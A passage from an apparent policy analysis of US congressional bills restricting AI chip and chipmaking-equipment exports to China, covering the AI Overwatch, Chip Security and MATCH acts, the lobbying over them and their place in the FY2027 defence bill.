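| AI Overwatch Act | Banks and Mast, Republicans | Ban sales of the best chips to China; let Congress review other sales | Main ban reported in the final defence bill | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton, Republican | Require a way to detect diverted chips | House version left committee 42-0; leaders agreed to put it in the defence bill | No |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts and Risch, Republicans; Schumer and Kim, Democrats | Restrict chipmaking machines, including those made by allies | Leaders agreed to include it, but a senator said it might slip to 2027 | No |
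| Cloud customer bill | Moolenaar, Republican; Gottheimer, Democrat | Make US cloud companies check who is renting their chips | Announced in June; no sign that it is in the defence bill | No |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Republican | Give American buyers first call on chips | Removed from the previous year's defence bill | Only while American buyers were waiting |

None of these bills was law when Xi came to Washington in September, so Trump was legally free to offer him Blackwell chips.

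### A ban on Blackwell sales

The AI Overwatch Act would have prevented the concession that Tokuda's letter warned about. Mast introduced it in the House in December 2025, and Jim Banks of Indiana leads the effort in the Senate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version that negotiators were considering in early December. That version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

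A ban that took effect at the end of December 2026 could expire in the middle of 2028, before the earliest date Trump has suggested for Blackwell sales. It would still protect against a reversal like his on the H20. If he had wanted to offer Blackwells to Xi at the next summit, the Act would have forced him to ask Congress first.

The 30-day review gives Congress little power to block a licence. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. To block a licence the president wanted, Congress would therefore need a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

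Congress already has a similar power over arms sales but has never blocked a sale with it. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The review period might do more by giving Congress notice of a licence before the chips are shipped. Congress could then hold hearings or question the buyers.

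Banks had tried a milder approach in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate put it in its defence bill that October, but negotiators took it out in December, the month Trump approved H200 sales to China. The act would have obstructed Blackwell sales only while chips were scarce, because Nvidia could have applied to sell the rest once American buyers had all they wanted.

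### Finding diverted chips

Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Roll Call, it would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government if a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March with no votes against it.

The House version is more flexible than "location tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Regular audits of a data centre would be enough. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some mechanism on every covered chip exported, and that mechanism would have to work "to the maximum extent practicable".

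Companies can check a chip's location by timing signals. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A faster reply would prove that the chip was closer than Shenzhen, but a slower one wouldn't show where it was, since networks also cause delays.

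Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits give a smuggler time to prepare. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back or borrow some to show them. Her criticism is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by choosing random inspections when it writes the rules. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, and notes that the May 2025 version of the bill had shorter deadlines.

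Tracking would not have stopped Trump from approving Blackwell sales. If he had approved them, tracking would only have confirmed that the chips reached the buyers he allowed.

### Chipmaking machines and cloud computing

The MATCH Act, led by Pete Ricketts, would restrict the machines that China needs to make its own chips. The Commerce and State departments would ask allied governments to adopt controls like America's, and Faisal reports that allies would have 150 days to do so. If they did not, the US would apply its own licensing rules to their companies' machines. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would be most affected.

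Negotiators had softened the bill's limits on servicing by early December. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would let it do so with US permission. The limits would affect machines that China already owns, because factories cannot run them for long without spare parts and skilled engineers.

The bill would not have stopped Trump from making a concession on Blackwell chips, but it would have made it harder for him to offer Xi chipmaking machines instead.

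In June, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a bill to address the renting of AI chips. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that it would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign customers were using data centres in the United States to train AI models. Export controls do little to prevent this, because the chips never leave the country. At the end of June the bill had no title or number.

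### Objections to the bills

In its letter of September 3, the Information Technology Industry Council asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill, arguing that even the impression of more government control over American technology would do harm. Foreign customers might fear that a chip that can report its location can also spy on them. The council also argued that Ricketts's bill would damage relations with allies.

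Nvidia itself has since weakened the argument that a tracking requirement would put customers off. On November 30 it announced that many cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. If customers accept tracking from Nvidia, a legal requirement should not deter many of them.

Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's campaign. Anthropic does not sell chips, and it competes with the Chinese developers who would have fewer of them, so it also has a commercial interest. OpenAI and Google share that interest, but they belong to the council that opposed Cotton's bill.

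Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* at the end of September that the two chipmakers were also lobbying the administration to remove or soften the limits. Nvidia had succeeded the year before, when the White House helped it get the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act, and asked Huang why he now claimed to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia also has less to lose than before, because it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

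The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act because it says the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, planned talks in Washington on December 9 and 10 to try to block the act, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions by consulting each other.

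The bill's 150 days are meant for that kind of consultation, but the threat at the end leaves allies little freedom to refuse. The bill's supporters have a practical reason for the threat, since Chinese factories could buy many of the same kinds of machines from Europe and Japan if only American companies stopped selling.

China denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains in July, when senators moved to add three of them to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in the machines, but its complaint about chips is less convincing, since Beijing was keeping out most of the licensed H200s.

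Bessent objected that the existing rules only needed enforcement. That may be fair for smuggling, which is already illegal, but it does not address Warren's point that a president can change the rules.

### What the final defence bill contains

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the original versions as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had only been through committee. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to add Cotton's bill to a large package of amendments, which was then held up until after the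 November elections.

The negotiators released their text as a new bill. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. To vote against the chip limits, a member would have to vote against all of that too.

RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported two limits on chips in the text:

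- The Commerce Department must deny every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based or registered in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.
- Shipments of certain other chips to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the shipments of those chips to customers in the United States.

The first limit would turn the presumption of denial into a ban. It would stop Trump from selling China the full Blackwell chip, the sale the signers most feared. It may not stop the sale of a slowed-down version, depending on where the bill sets the threshold. A B100 with its performance cut in half would have a lower TPP than the H200, so a threshold meant to allow the H200 could also allow that chip.

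The second limit closely resembles the cap in BIS's January rule. A company that had shipped 400,000 of a chip to American customers could send up to 200,000 to China. Nvidia could still sell H200s there, but BIS could no longer raise the cap by itself. A slowed-down Blackwell made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero if the cap applies to each chip separately. If the cap applies to all such chips together, Nvidia could count its American sales of other chips toward the Blackwell's quota.

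The MATCH Act's place in the bill was less certain. Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. But days later, shortly before the text came out, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and that Congress might not consider it until 2027.

### Did the Nvidia affair change Republican votes?

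Republicans supported most of these limits before the first reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had grown close to Huang. The 42-0 committee vote was in March, seven months before those reports. Republicans also led all three of the main bills, and senators began moving them into the defence bill in July. No bill had recorded votes both before and after the reports, so nobody can count how many Republicans changed their minds.

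The affair probably mattered most in the final negotiations. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on November 24 that many Republicans expected tighter controls to pass, possibly with enough votes to override a veto. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, told Politico that Warren and several of the committee's Republicans would pursue Nvidia even if pressure from Trump reduced Republican interest in the bill. The day before, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang after Trump assured the board that Huang was not a security risk. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) says that decision added to demands for stricter limits.

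Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, made the clearest move. He first signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that he gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. He would have found it awkward to question Huang about smuggled chips on television while holding up a bill to track them, though he could have had other reasons for his support.

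The outcome also differed from 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got a chip measure removed at the last stage. Bessent opposed new legislation in mid-November 2026, but three weeks later the final text contained a stronger limit than the 2025 measure. The H200 sales had angered members of both parties in the meantime, so the affair was probably not the only cause.

Trump could still veto the bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, with the support of most Republicans in both chambers.
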